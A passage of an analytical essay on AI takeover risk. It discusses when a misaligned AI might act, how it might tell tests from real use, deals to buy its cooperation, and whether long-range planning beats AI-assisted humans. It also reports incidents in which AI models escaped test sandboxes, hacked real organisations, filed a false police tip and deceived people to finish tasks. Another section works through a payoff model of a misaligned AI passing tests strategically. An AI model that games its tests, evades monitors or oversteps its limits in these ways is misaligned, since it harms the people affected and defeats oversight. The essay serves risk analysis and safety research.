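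These models are at least a year old, and newer ones may judge their own abilities more accurately. In Barkan and colleagues' tests, calibration improved from one Claude model to the next, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. Some overconfidence is easy to correct. Kaddour and colleagues used the results of GPT-5.2-Codex's tasks to adjust its estimates of its own success statistically. The adjusted estimates matched its average success rate almost perfectly, but separated good solutions from bad no better than before.

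But that correction needs a record of successes and failures, and nobody has one for taking over the world. In *Will an overconfident AGI mistakenly expect to conquer the world* (2023), Bayesian Investor similarly expects advanced AI to be well calibrated on predictions that are easy to test, but sees no reason why an early system would be well calibrated about new kinds of interactions with people. Rivals could also force such a system to act before it had time to learn.

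### Would a system able to win also be rational about timing?

People who take the danger seriously disagree about how well a misaligned system would choose its moment. Some expect that any system with more than about a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity would reason well in general, including about when to act, so reckless attempts would come mostly from systems too weak to matter. Others expect some systems to try to break out too early and others to wait too long. They accept that a system capable of winning would understand the world well, but training may never have rewarded it for thinking clearly about whether a retrained copy would still share its aims.

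*The bullseye framework*, an essay that argues against AI doom, supports the second view. It claims that training removes the flaws that hurt a system's performance in its own field but leaves other flaws in place. Bobby Fischer's conspiracy theories, for example, did not weaken his chess. A reply to the essay points out that developers may well train AI in many of the skills a takeover needs, such as strategic planning and getting people to do what it wants.

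That reply is convincing about carrying out a takeover but less so about timing one. A company that trains a system to plan product launches will teach it something about when to move against competitors, but not how quickly the system's own goals are drifting. The company doesn't know that either, so it can't grade the answer. The first view is more likely to hold for systems far above human level, which could work out a great deal without feedback. For systems only just able to win, a spread seems more plausible.

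### When the opportunity may be a test

Even a well-calibrated system has to know whether an opportunity is real. Developers can stage a fake one, such as an unguarded password, to see what the system does. If the system can always recognise a test, it will behave well in tests and badly afterwards, which makes the tests useless.

Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, work out what happens if it can't. In their model, a developer gives an AI a number of tests that look exactly like the real task and erases its memory after each one. The developer puts the AI to use only if it behaves well in every test. For a misaligned AI, misbehaving in real use is worth R, having to behave well in real use costs 1, and never being used is worth 0. It cannot tell the rounds apart, so it has to behave well with the same probability, p, in all of them. With N tests,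 its expected payoff is:

p^N × [(1 − p)R − p]

If p is 1, the AI passes every test but then also behaves well in real use, which it dislikes. If p is 0, it fails the first test. The best value lies in between:

p = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1)

Suppose R is 9. With ten tests, the misaligned AI has an 82% chance of behaving well in each round and a 13% chance of passing them all. With fifty tests, its chance of behaving well in each round rises to 88%, but its chance of passing them all falls to 0.2%. An aligned AI passes every time, so with enough tests the developer can tell the two apart almost perfectly.

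This result still holds if the AI gets clues about whether it is in a test or in real use, as long as every clue it might see in real use also appears regularly in tests. That condition is hard to meet in Yampolskiy's scenario because developers would struggle to simulate twenty years of running a country's power grid, even though they can fake an unguarded password.

Yampolskiy's patient system also differs from the misaligned AI in the model, which would rather never be used than have to behave well. The patient system would behave well for years to keep its place. Chen and colleagues show that a developer can make a patient AI behave well all the time, provided that it can't tell real use from a test. Tests would then never expose it, but it would never misbehave in real use either. It would behave well only until it found an opportunity it was sure was real.

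### Making a deal instead

A weak misaligned system might do better to bargain than to wait. Redwood Research imagines a system in 2028 that has automated software engineering but has no realistic chance of seizing power. It quietly sabotages some safety research, finds no opportunity worth the risk and is soon obsolete. Its successor, also misaligned, seizes power. People might have prevented this by paying the first system to reveal its misalignment, stop the sabotage and report the security holes it had found.

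The payment might be a donation to a foundation whose trustees look after the system's interests. Redwood Research has in mind systems with less than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future. If such a system thought there was a 10% chance that people would keep their word, it should accept any offer worth more than a tenth of what it would get by winning. A small offer could be enough if the system wants something modest, such as its own well-being or better treatment of animals, but the offer would have to be enormous if it values every additional galaxy as much as the last. The system in the worked model, with a 58% chance of victory, would want at least 58% of the value of winning, even if it trusted people completely.

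Trust is the main obstacle. An AI is not a legal person, so it cannot sue if people break the agreement. Opening negotiations may reveal that it is misaligned, and people could then retrain it and give it nothing. It would also have good reason to suspect a trick, because researchers plant false beliefs in models, as Højmark and colleagues did with invented documents about graders. Redwood Research suggests building a record of kept promises, starting with small deals that reward the AI immediately.

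People, in turn, must check whether the system has kept its side of the deal. They can easily verify some kinds of help, such as a report of a security hole, but not a promise to stop sabotaging research. Redwood Research therefore proposes holding most of the payment in escrow until people have better tools for identifying a system's motives, perhaps long after the system is retired. An impatient system would see little value in this offer, so the willingness to wait that makes Yampolskiy's AI dangerous would also make it easier to pay in this way.

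## Would better long-range planning be enough to outwit people who have AI tools of their own?

A misaligned system that chooses its moment well still has to beat the people it faces, and they will have AI too. Barak and Edelman based their 2022 case against an AI takeover on this point. Unlike chess players, who may not consult an engine during a game, these people can use any tool they have. In Barak and Edelman's view, the contest that matters is between an AI with long-term goals and people helped by AI systems with short-term goals.

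A goal is short-term in their sense if someone can judge the result on its own merits, as with a bridge design or a piece of software. A long-term goal, such as raising a company's value over ten years, needs a strategy that nobody can confidently assess until someone has carried it out.

### Two hypotheses and two companies

Barak and Edelman think that loss of control depends on two hypotheses. The first is that a powerful AI with long-term goals will exist, which they accept for the sake of argument. The second is that in several key domains only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful, so a country or company using only short-term AI would be at a severe disadvantage. They think the second is necessary because a hostile AI would have to be stronger than future people with powerful short-term AI, not just people today.

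They imagine two competing companies. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other is run entirely by AI. An AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The human chief executive can follow that reasoning and later check whether market share rose. An AI chief executive would have an advantage only if its best strategies had no such explanation, like a queen sacrifice that a player can justify only by working through an enormous tree of moves and replies. To benefit, the board would have to trust it blindly and see the strategy through to the end.

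Barak and Edelman see almost no evidence that plans built on long chains of moves and countermoves work outside games. They think real events are too unpredictable for such plans, so they expect AI to have a much bigger advantage over people as an engineer than as a chief executive.

This argument would still work even if an AI planned as well as the best human leaders, or slightly better. It is also stronger because checking an idea is usually easier than finding it. It took generations of scientists to discover quantum mechanics, but undergraduates can learn it. If an AI can find a good strategy and explain it, a human leader can use it too.

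The second hypothesis could be true even if long-range planning had little use. If training tends to produce long-term goals by accident, the most powerful AI engineers and advisers may have such goals too. People would then have to choose between weak tools and tools they could not trust.

### How far ahead can skill see?

The claim that skill adds less over longer horizons has a precise form in chaotic systems, where small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in today's measurements is e, and errors double every d days. If a forecast is useful until its error reaches L, it stays useful for

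T = d × log₂(L/e)

days. With a starting error of 10 km, a limit of 300 km and a doubling time of two days, the forecast is useful for about 9.8 days. Halving the starting error adds two days. Doubling the range to 19.6 days requires measurements 30 times as accurate.

Barak and Edelman expect a sophisticated forecaster's advantage over a simple rule to shrink eventually, because neither can do better than a rough average when predicting far enough ahead. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's advice to concentrate on questions between the very easy and the impossible, where effort helps most.

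Weather was one of their main examples, and AI has since improved hurricane forecasts considerably. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), its model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, an improvement that would normally take about a decade. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that in the 2026 season up to 6 September, DeepMind's forecasts of storms' paths did especially well at four and five days, beating the US National Hurricane Center's by as much as 30% at five days. DeepMind's model had also beaten the official forecast at nearly every range in 2025, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026).

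If errors in a storm's predicted path grew in proportion to time, a 30% reduction at five days would make the forecast as accurate as an older one at three and a half days. The benefit of extra skill was therefore still large at the longest range compared. That is compatible with the argument, since Barak and Edelman put the best range for heavy computation in weather forecasting at days to weeks. But the limits of useful prediction can move further than experts expect. Google DeepMind got state-of-the-art predictions of storm strength using a grid of 28 by 28 km, although forecasters had thought this required a very fine grid. Its researchers don't fully understand why the coarser grid works.

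The improvement was also uneven. In the 2026 season, DeepMind's model only matched the official forecasts of storm strength, and a method that blends several models and corrects their biases was more accurate than both.

Official hurricane forecasters had an AI tool, DeepMind's model, which helped them predict Hurricane Melissa's rapid strengthening and its landfall in Jamaica in 2025. Yet their own forecasts of storms' paths were less accurate on average than the model's, partly because they deliberately change their predictions gradually. Officials planning an evacuation need a steady forecast, so this makes the forecast more useful in a way that average error does not measure. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, the AI had much smaller errors overall, but its forecasts jumped around. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, thought the official forecast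 had settled on the right path sooner, according to Local 10.

### Forecasting people and politics

World events are harder to forecast than storms, but skill can extend the range a long way. In Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, the best volunteers, known as superforecasters, were more accurate 300 days ahead than ordinary participants were 100 days ahead. In his earlier research, however, political experts' accuracy fell towards chance at around five years. Both findings are consistent with skill mattering a great deal over months and much less over many years.

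AI systems have been catching up with the superforecasters. In ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, people and language models estimate the probabilities of future events. Their score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best language model. A forecaster would get roughly those scores by always giving 72% and 68%, respectively, to the outcome that occurred. A straight-line projection had AI matching superforecasters in late 2026, so the gap may have closed since.

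Matching people at forecasting would still fall far short of the lead that chess engines have over people. A human leader could also ask an AI for forecasts, so forecasting gives a hostile AI an advantage only if its forecasts are better than those its opponents can get. To test the argument about time horizons directly, researchers would need to compare the AI's lead over people on questions about next month with its lead on questions about the next several years.

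Strategy also differs from forecasting because a strategist can influence what happens. For example, a company unsure whether a supplier will stay loyal can sign a contract with it. Some long-range plans also need very little prediction. Money, allies and better technology are useful in most futures, so a system could spend years acquiring them without knowing which one will happen. Barak and Edelman could reply that people can follow such a simple plan too. The AI's advantage would then have to come from carrying it out better.

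### What Swedish army tests can tell us

The essay's evidence about human leaders comes from Sweden, which tested nearly all young men for military service. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) linked the results for men born between 1951 and 1980 to their later occupations. Most took the tests at 18. The cognitive test covered skills such as problem solving and verbal reasoning, and psychologists scored leadership after an interview. Both scores run from 1 to 9.

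| Occupation | Cognitive score | Approximate standard deviations above average | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 6.1 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 6.4 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 6.8 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 6.5 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
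| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 6.5 |

Heads of large firms earned about three times as much as doctors but had lower cognitive scores. Barak and Edelman argue that if the ability to process information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the population. They acknowledge that companies might do better with cleverer chief executives, but find it implausible that firms paying such high salaries would keep overlooking cleverer candidates.

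However, the average score of people in a job is poor evidence of what more ability would add. Suppose business success correlates at only 0.25 with cognitive scores, both follow a bell curve, and the most successful 0.1% of men run large firms. Those men would score about 0.84 standard deviations above average, almost exactly the Swedish figure. Yet a man who scored three standard deviations above average would be about 11 times as likely to reach the top as a man with an average score. The executives' average is low because men with such high scores are rare and success also depends on many other things, such as luck, ambition and charm.

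Another problem with the comparison is that doctors' high scores may reflect how medical schools choose students as much as what the job requires. The schools select largely by grades, which are closely related to the abilities measured by the cognitive test, whereas nobody has to pass an exam to run a company.

*Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) provides better evidence about the value of extra ability. It examines the cognitive scores, noncognitive scores and height of male Swedish chief executives. Pay rose almost linearly with these traits, which makes it unlikely that extra ability stops raising pay above some level. But the traits correlated fairly weakly with pay, firm size and executives' own effects on company policy, and chief executives differed from other skilled professionals most in noncognitive ability.

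Other findings from the same research favour Barak and Edelman. In an earlier version from 2014, Adams and colleagues found that heads of large companies were in the top 5% for their traits but the top 0.2% for pay, and that the traits explained less than a quarter of their extra pay. Knüpfer points out, in Science Norway's *The people who become CEOs aren’t necessarily the smartest in the company*, that the head of a large firm often has more than a hundred subordinates with higher scores. Being very clever is not enough to become a chief executive. But none of these studies could test whether a much cleverer but otherwise identical chief executive would do a much better job.

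The range of human ability may also be a poor guide to what machines can do. Barak and Edelman estimate that an average worker reads or hears about 2 million tokens a year. At that rate, a worker would need 500,000 years to get through the trillion tokens that Barak and Edelman expected future models to train on, a far larger gap than any between two Swedish conscripts. A chief executive who reads 1,000 pages of reports a day sees only what colleagues have chosen to include, while an AI could read the original records of every sale and complaint.

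The human chief executive could have AI advisers do that reading. But the advisers must then either summarize what they find so that a person can absorb it, which loses information, or make most of the decisions themselves, which leaves the human as chief executive in name only. How much this matters depends on how often a good decision relies on details that no summary would include.

### Winning without seeing further

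An AI might defeat people who plan as well as it does, because speed and numbers also matter in strategy. A system that notices an opportunity in seconds can act before a committee has time to meet. Thousands of copies can negotiate, write software and watch rivals at the same time, without the delays and distrust that slow large human organisations. A system with these advantages could make short plans and revise them whenever something unexpected happened.

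The system may also need only one scheme to succeed, while defenders have to stop them all. If it can try 100 independent schemes, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 63%. But this assumes that failed attempts have no consequences. If people shut the system down after its first failure, having 100 schemes is no better than having one, and it still has to choose the right moment to act. Having many schemes helps most when failures are hard to notice or trace.

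An AI with excellent engineering skills but ordinary foresight might break into computer networks, spread copies of itself and only then work out what to do next. But defenders could use similar AI to find and repair the networks' weaknesses first. Barak and Edelman suggest that short-term AI could greatly expand the use of software whose security is mathematically proven. They also favour this work because it protects against human criminals as well as hostile AI.

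Such a proof covers only what its designers thought to include, so it may not rule out a flaw in the hardware or an employee giving away a password. Other defences, such as those against biological weapons, are even harder to verify. After finding a weakness, the defender still has to get thousands of organisations to fix it.

Persuasion may be another weak point. Barak and Edelman doubt that intelligence gives much of an advantage in persuasion, and point to how hard it is to talk a dog out of a bone. But people often get bones away from dogs by offering something better, which another dog would be unlikely to manage. An AI could also pay people to act on its behalf, and they might not know what they were working for.

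### Do people use their tools well?

Short-term AI protects people only if it works for them and they use it well. If their AI monitors are also misaligned, the monitors may ignore a hostile system or help it. If the monitors are aligned but often raise false alarms, people may learn to ignore them. Competition can also discourage careful checking, because a company that carefully checks every AI decision may lose business to one that doesn't.

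*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the teams did worse than the better of the two alone. Adding AI helped when the person was better than the AI, but adding a person to a better AI usually made the results worse. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks.

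Chess followed a similar course. Barak and Edelman note that teams of people and engines consistently beat engines alone in tournaments during the 1990s and 2000s. They found no major tournament of this kind after AlphaZero, presumably because the human partner no longer helped. The chief executive's contribution could disappear in the same way if an AI adviser became much better at the whole job. Barak and Edelman argue that this won't happen soon, because running a company is much less predictable than chess.

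People usually choose leaders they trust, which gives them an advantage over AI that chess does not test. An AI would probably have to be much better than a human candidate before voters or a company board preferred it. Barak has argued that a deceptive AI no better than people at long-term planning would be one more hostile actor in a world that already has many. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025), written after he joined OpenAI, he argued that humanity could survive even an unaligned superintelligence, but also that AI safety would not solve itself. The comparison with existing hostile actors is reassuring only if the AI can neither copy itself widely nor gain control of the tools people would use against it.

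### AI in charge of a company

In *AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs* (2024), Hamza Mudassir and colleagues had GPT-4o and 344 people, including students and senior bank executives, each run a company in a simulation of the American car industry, where a board could dismiss them. GPT-4o did better than the best human players on most measures, especially designing products and controlling costs. But it did badly after sudden shocks such as a market collapse, and the board dismissed it sooner than it dismissed the best students.

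This is roughly what Barak and Edelman would predict, with the AI better at optimising under known conditions and worse when conditions changed unexpectedly. But GPT-4o is more than two years old, so newer models may handle shocks better, and the human players were not experienced car executives. More importantly, the experiment compared an AI with people, whereas the essay's argument is about people with AI advisers.

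In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya access to an AI mentor based on GPT-4 and found no overall effect on business performance. Owners who had been doing well improved, while those who had been struggling did worse. Good advice seems to be of little use to people who can't tell which parts to follow. If that is also true of governments and large companies, the best-run ones might keep up with an AI that plans far ahead, but the others might fall behind, and a hostile AI could concentrate on them.

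### How to measure the returns to long-range skill

A more direct experiment would have three kinds of management compete in the same simulated market: an AI alone, experienced managers with AI advisers, and experienced managers without them. The advisers should use the same model as the AI working alone, so that the result doesn't depend on who has the better model. Some contests would last a few simulated months and others ten years, with shocks that nobody could specifically prepare for. Researchers could also slow the AI down and limit it to a single copy, to separate the effect of better planning from the effects of speed and running many copies.

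Better long-range planning would seem to add little if the AI's lead over the assisted managers shrank as the contests grew longer, and if extra planning time made little difference. Its successful strategies would also make sense to the managers when it explained them in advance. A company would then lose very little by refusing to follow a plan that nobody understood.

Better long-range planning would appear to give a large advantage if the AI's lead grew with the length of the contest, or if managers regularly lost because they overruled advice that turned out to be right. The most worrying result would be an AI that kept winning with strategies its human rivals could not understand even after seeing them work. An adviser could not teach that skill by explaining its reasoning, so managers could benefit from it only by following the advice without understanding it.

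## What do gaps in a system's abilities mean for the danger it poses?

A misaligned system could be one of the best hackers in the world and still be a poor judge of the people it was trying to fool. A capability gap like this, where a system falls well short of people in one ability but matches or beats them in others, might protect people in two ways. A system that overestimates its abilities may try something it can't finish, alerting people while they can still respond. People may also learn to exploit the weakness. But neither helps much if the system can do great damage without the ability it lacks.

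### Would clumsy attempts come first?

In AI safety, a "warning shot" is a failure that reveals a danger without causing a catastrophe. Early writers on AI risk often assumed there would be no warning shots. They argued that a system clever enough to seize power would also be clever enough to behave perfectly until it could succeed.

That argument assumes that a system develops good judgement no later than the ability to win. Current AI gives some reason to doubt this. Developers replace models every few months, so a misaligned model that waits is likely to be replaced or have its goals changed. Its judgement may also lag behind its other skills, and a model that overrated its chances of escape as badly as coding agents have overrated their own solutions would try to escape too soon.

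Suppose that 20 misaligned models come before the first one that could win, and each has a 10% chance of making a visible attempt. The chance of at least one attempt is then 88%. But if people recognise only one attempt in five, the chance that they recognise at least one falls to 33%. These figures hold only if the models act independently. Models with similar training might all hold back for the same reason, which would make it more likely that none makes a visible attempt.

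Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes misbehaviour that people noticed. During tests and internal work, Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and got round restrictions on data and on their own web access. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

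In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in a form suggesting that it might have information about one of them. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Police learned about it only when Anthropic told them in October, and they criticised the company for the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

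Nothing in these cases looks like long-range planning. A model gains nothing from a false murder tip, and Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. A model secretly pursuing a long-term plan would have good reason to avoid such behaviour, because it attracts attention. The incidents are strong evidence that some models are reckless, but weak evidence about whether any model is patient.

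Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has hidden long-term aims. An incident that is equally likely with or without such aims should leave that estimate at 10%, and one that is twice as likely with them should raise it only to about 18%.

Repairs can also make the remaining evidence harder to interpret. Anthropic is sensibly changing its training to reduce this kind of misbehaviour, but training can penalise only what a model does, so it would correct a reckless model but not a patient one. A year without incidents could then mean either that the problem was gone or that only its quieter form remained.

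### Warnings that are hard to interpret

Much more serious incidents came to light in July. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's models used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape an isolated test environment and break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude reached the open internet and attacked real organisations.

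Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to operational failures. A mistake in the test setup had connected Claude to the internet, and Claude had repeatedly written that everything it saw was a simulation. Six weeks later, after a closer investigation that also uncovered a fourth incident, Anthropic changed its mind. It now thinks Claude's reasoning was biased towards the conclusion that let it continue, and that the company should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were.

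Politicians received the milder interpretation too. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress the hacking was best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, and later backed away from that account. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. If a developer with every transcript can misread an incident for six weeks, outsiders are unlikely to interpret one correctly in the first days, when public attention is greatest.

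But people took these warnings seriously. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that blocks a model's attempts to break out of a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety, and that a number of researchers and industry leaders now think the risk justifies slowing AI development soon. AI progress also seemed to accelerate around the time of the incidents, so it is hard to say how much of this change the incidents caused.

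Cotra also points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. Without one, each side can interpret a new incident to fit what it already believes. Researchers who fear the worst may be tempted to exaggerate an ambiguous case, and after several exaggerated alarms the public may dismiss a real one. Companies and governments could reduce this problem by deciding how to respond to each kind of incident before anyone has a particular model to defend.

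### Beating a superhuman Go program

The clearest evidence that an otherwise superhuman system can still have a weakness comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues used RL to train a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, a leading Go program that learned mostly from self-play, as AlphaZero did. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at settings strong enough to beat any person.

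The attacking program is bad enough at Go that amateurs can beat it, but it beats KataGo with a trick. It lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring, though a decent human player would see the threat coming.

People could also learn the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 out of 15 against a KataGo program without computer help during play. The same approach worked against Leela Zero, another top program, so the weakness was not limited to one network.

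KataGo's developers began training it to resist the trick. Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues tested that defense and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). Some of the defenses protected against known attacks, but the researchers could train new attackers that usually beat each of the three.

| Repair | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on positions built to show the trick | 91% |
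| Nine rounds of training against successive attackers | 81% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring. This is surprising because such a problem should be easy to fix in Go. The rules never change, the program plays far above human level on average, and it trains almost entirely by playing against an opponent trying to win.

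These results suggest that more capability will not automatically remove a system's blind spots. However, the attack has serious limits as a plan for defending people. The attacker practised against a fixed copy of KataGo for an enormous number of games, and its losses had no consequences. In a real conflict, people may get only one try, and a system that keeps learning may change its behaviour after the first surprise. The weakness also did not help KataGo's human opponents until researchers found how to exploit it.

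Developers hold a copy of the system's parameters, so they can practice against it in private, which an ordinary opponent can't do. But a hostile system might also find blind spots in the AI models that people use as monitors. Superhuman Go programs have proved hard to repair, so weaker and more general monitors probably have blind spots too.

### Why assessors called the risk low

Several recent assessments of AI risk rely on gaps in systems' abilities. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It focused on "rogue deployments", groups of agents that run on their own without people's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust.

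METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort by the company to shut it down. It lists strategic judgement, stealth, and modelling adversaries as weaknesses. The same agents could complete engineering projects that take experts days or weeks when the work was easy to check.

METR also found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions in order to finish, or appear to finish. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took extreme action to gain long-term power. The motive it saw most often therefore concerned only the task at hand.

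The assessment was limited because the companies took part voluntarily. Each company could withdraw without the public being told, and could remove details about itself from the published version. METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor important to its conclusions. Still, it had direct access to the companies' best internal models, which few outsiders get.

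Anthropic has made a similar argument about its own models. The main part of its *Risk Report* (2026) on misalignment opens with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR reviewed that part in October (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly light and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication, though it removed nothing.

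Reassurance based on gaps in a system's abilities can quickly become outdated. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from that summer's models as very low but not fully negligible. METR (2025) agreed that the risk was low, partly because of the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4, which was unreliable beyond tens of minutes of autonomous work. Within four months, Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that by August, Anthropic had raised its rating from very low to low.

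Even specialists have trouble predicting when such limits will disappear. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR revisits her January forecast that the best time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, it had reached about half that. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. A gap could therefore close before anyone has a test that can detect the change.

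Something like this may already have happened with AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A single gap can limit the danger a system poses even as its other abilities improve. Suppose a takeover would require breaking into computers, staying hidden and outmanoeuvring the people trying to stop it. A system with a 90% chance of managing each of the first two tasks but only a 5% chance of managing the third would succeed about 4% of the time. If better training raised that 5% to 90%, its overall chance would rise to 73%, an 18-fold increase, although its average score across the three abilities would rise by less than half.

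This calculation treats the abilities as separate and equally necessary, so it may overstate how much protection the gap provides. A system that was bad at outmanoeuvring people could still work too fast for them to respond, or recruit a person who was good at it. Anthropic says its own assessment is limited because covert capabilities might be stronger than it believes, and relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

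### Hacking without a larger plan

Some kinds of harm don't require the missing abilities. In the worst of Anthropic's four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve a secret from a simulated network but instead published malicious code in a public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Claude used credentials from one of them to enter a real security company's database. The runs in the four incidents took 10 to 34 hours of active work, so the models could keep working for a long time. But Anthropic found no goal beyond the exercise and no attempt to hide the evidence.

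When Anthropic recreated such a situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. In less artificial tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

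In these tests, Claude was asked to carry out a cyberattack and ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use and has found that its new blocking monitors reliably catch it. Breaking into a system is also much easier than keeping control of it, because the owners can disconnect machines and restore their files.

These are good reasons to doubt that hacking skill alone could give an AI lasting power. They are less reassuring about temporary damage, because patients may die if a hospital loses its records for a week. A person can also supply whatever the system lacks. For example, a criminal with patience, a motive and some knowledge of the victim could use an AI that has only the technical skill.

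### An army of mediocre strategists

AI systems with only ordinary judgement might still be dangerous in large numbers. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, argued that AI would not need to be cleverer than people to defeat them. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Using Cotra's estimates, he calculated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That many copies could do research, earn money and acquire equipment, and if they shared a hostile aim, they would amount to a rival civilisation.

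Karnofsky's argument requires roughly human-level ability across the board, though not superhuman strategy. Copies of a system with a serious gap would all have that gap. The majority of 101 independent advisers is right about 98% of the time if each adviser is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. Copies of one model are also not independent, and if they all make the same mistakes, the majority is no more accurate than a single copy.

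Copies would also need computers, electricity and a way to coordinate without people noticing. A company can stop the copies by switching off a data centre if it knows something is wrong and they have not spread elsewhere. METR's finding about robustness matters here because a small deployment that people can find and shut down has no time to grow into a population.

Running many copies of a system helps most with work that can be split into parts whose results are easy to check. A thousand copies can search a thousand programs for flaws, and one success is useful even if the other 999 fail. Extra copies help much less in a negotiation, because they can't try a thousand approaches on the same person and keep the best. Many copies of a system that is poor at strategy would therefore be most dangerous when doing engineering work.

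### Harm that no system intends

A group of agents can also cause harm when none of them is hostile. If each agent assumes another has checked the work, the group may miss a mistake that one agent working alone would have caught, as sometimes happens in large organisations.

Putting one agent in charge of safety would be an easy remedy, which weakens the case for treating such failures as a fundamental danger. But somebody has to apply it, and companies may combine agents from several suppliers without making anyone responsible for the whole system. The agent in charge also helps only if it can detect the problem, so it could miss problems that none of the agents can detect.

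In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe unplanned harm on a much larger scale. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture spreads through human minds. If AI takes over more of these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want, even if every AI does what its owner asks.

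The process could reinforce itself. A firm that replaces its staff with AI grows faster than one that does not, which gives its owners more money to influence the law. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less need to please voters. Competition rewards each small step as it happens, so nobody has to plan the process and no AI has to wait for the right moment to act.

Critics can object that people would still own the companies and elect the governments, and could use AI to notice the trend and organise against it. Ownership has survived big changes in technology, and pensioners keep considerable political power although few of them work. Kulveit and colleagues reply that changes in other institutions can reduce people's influence over one, so a vote may have less influence when the state no longer depends on its citizens' work or taxes.

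Gaps in AI's abilities also affect how quickly people lose influence to it. If AI remains weak at open-ended judgement, people will keep many of the jobs that give them influence. But this won't protect them if organisations hand over decisions before AI can make them well, perhaps because it is cheaper or because a competitor has already done so. People could then lose influence to systems that use it badly, which would be worse in some ways than losing it to competent ones.

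### A poor adviser on safety

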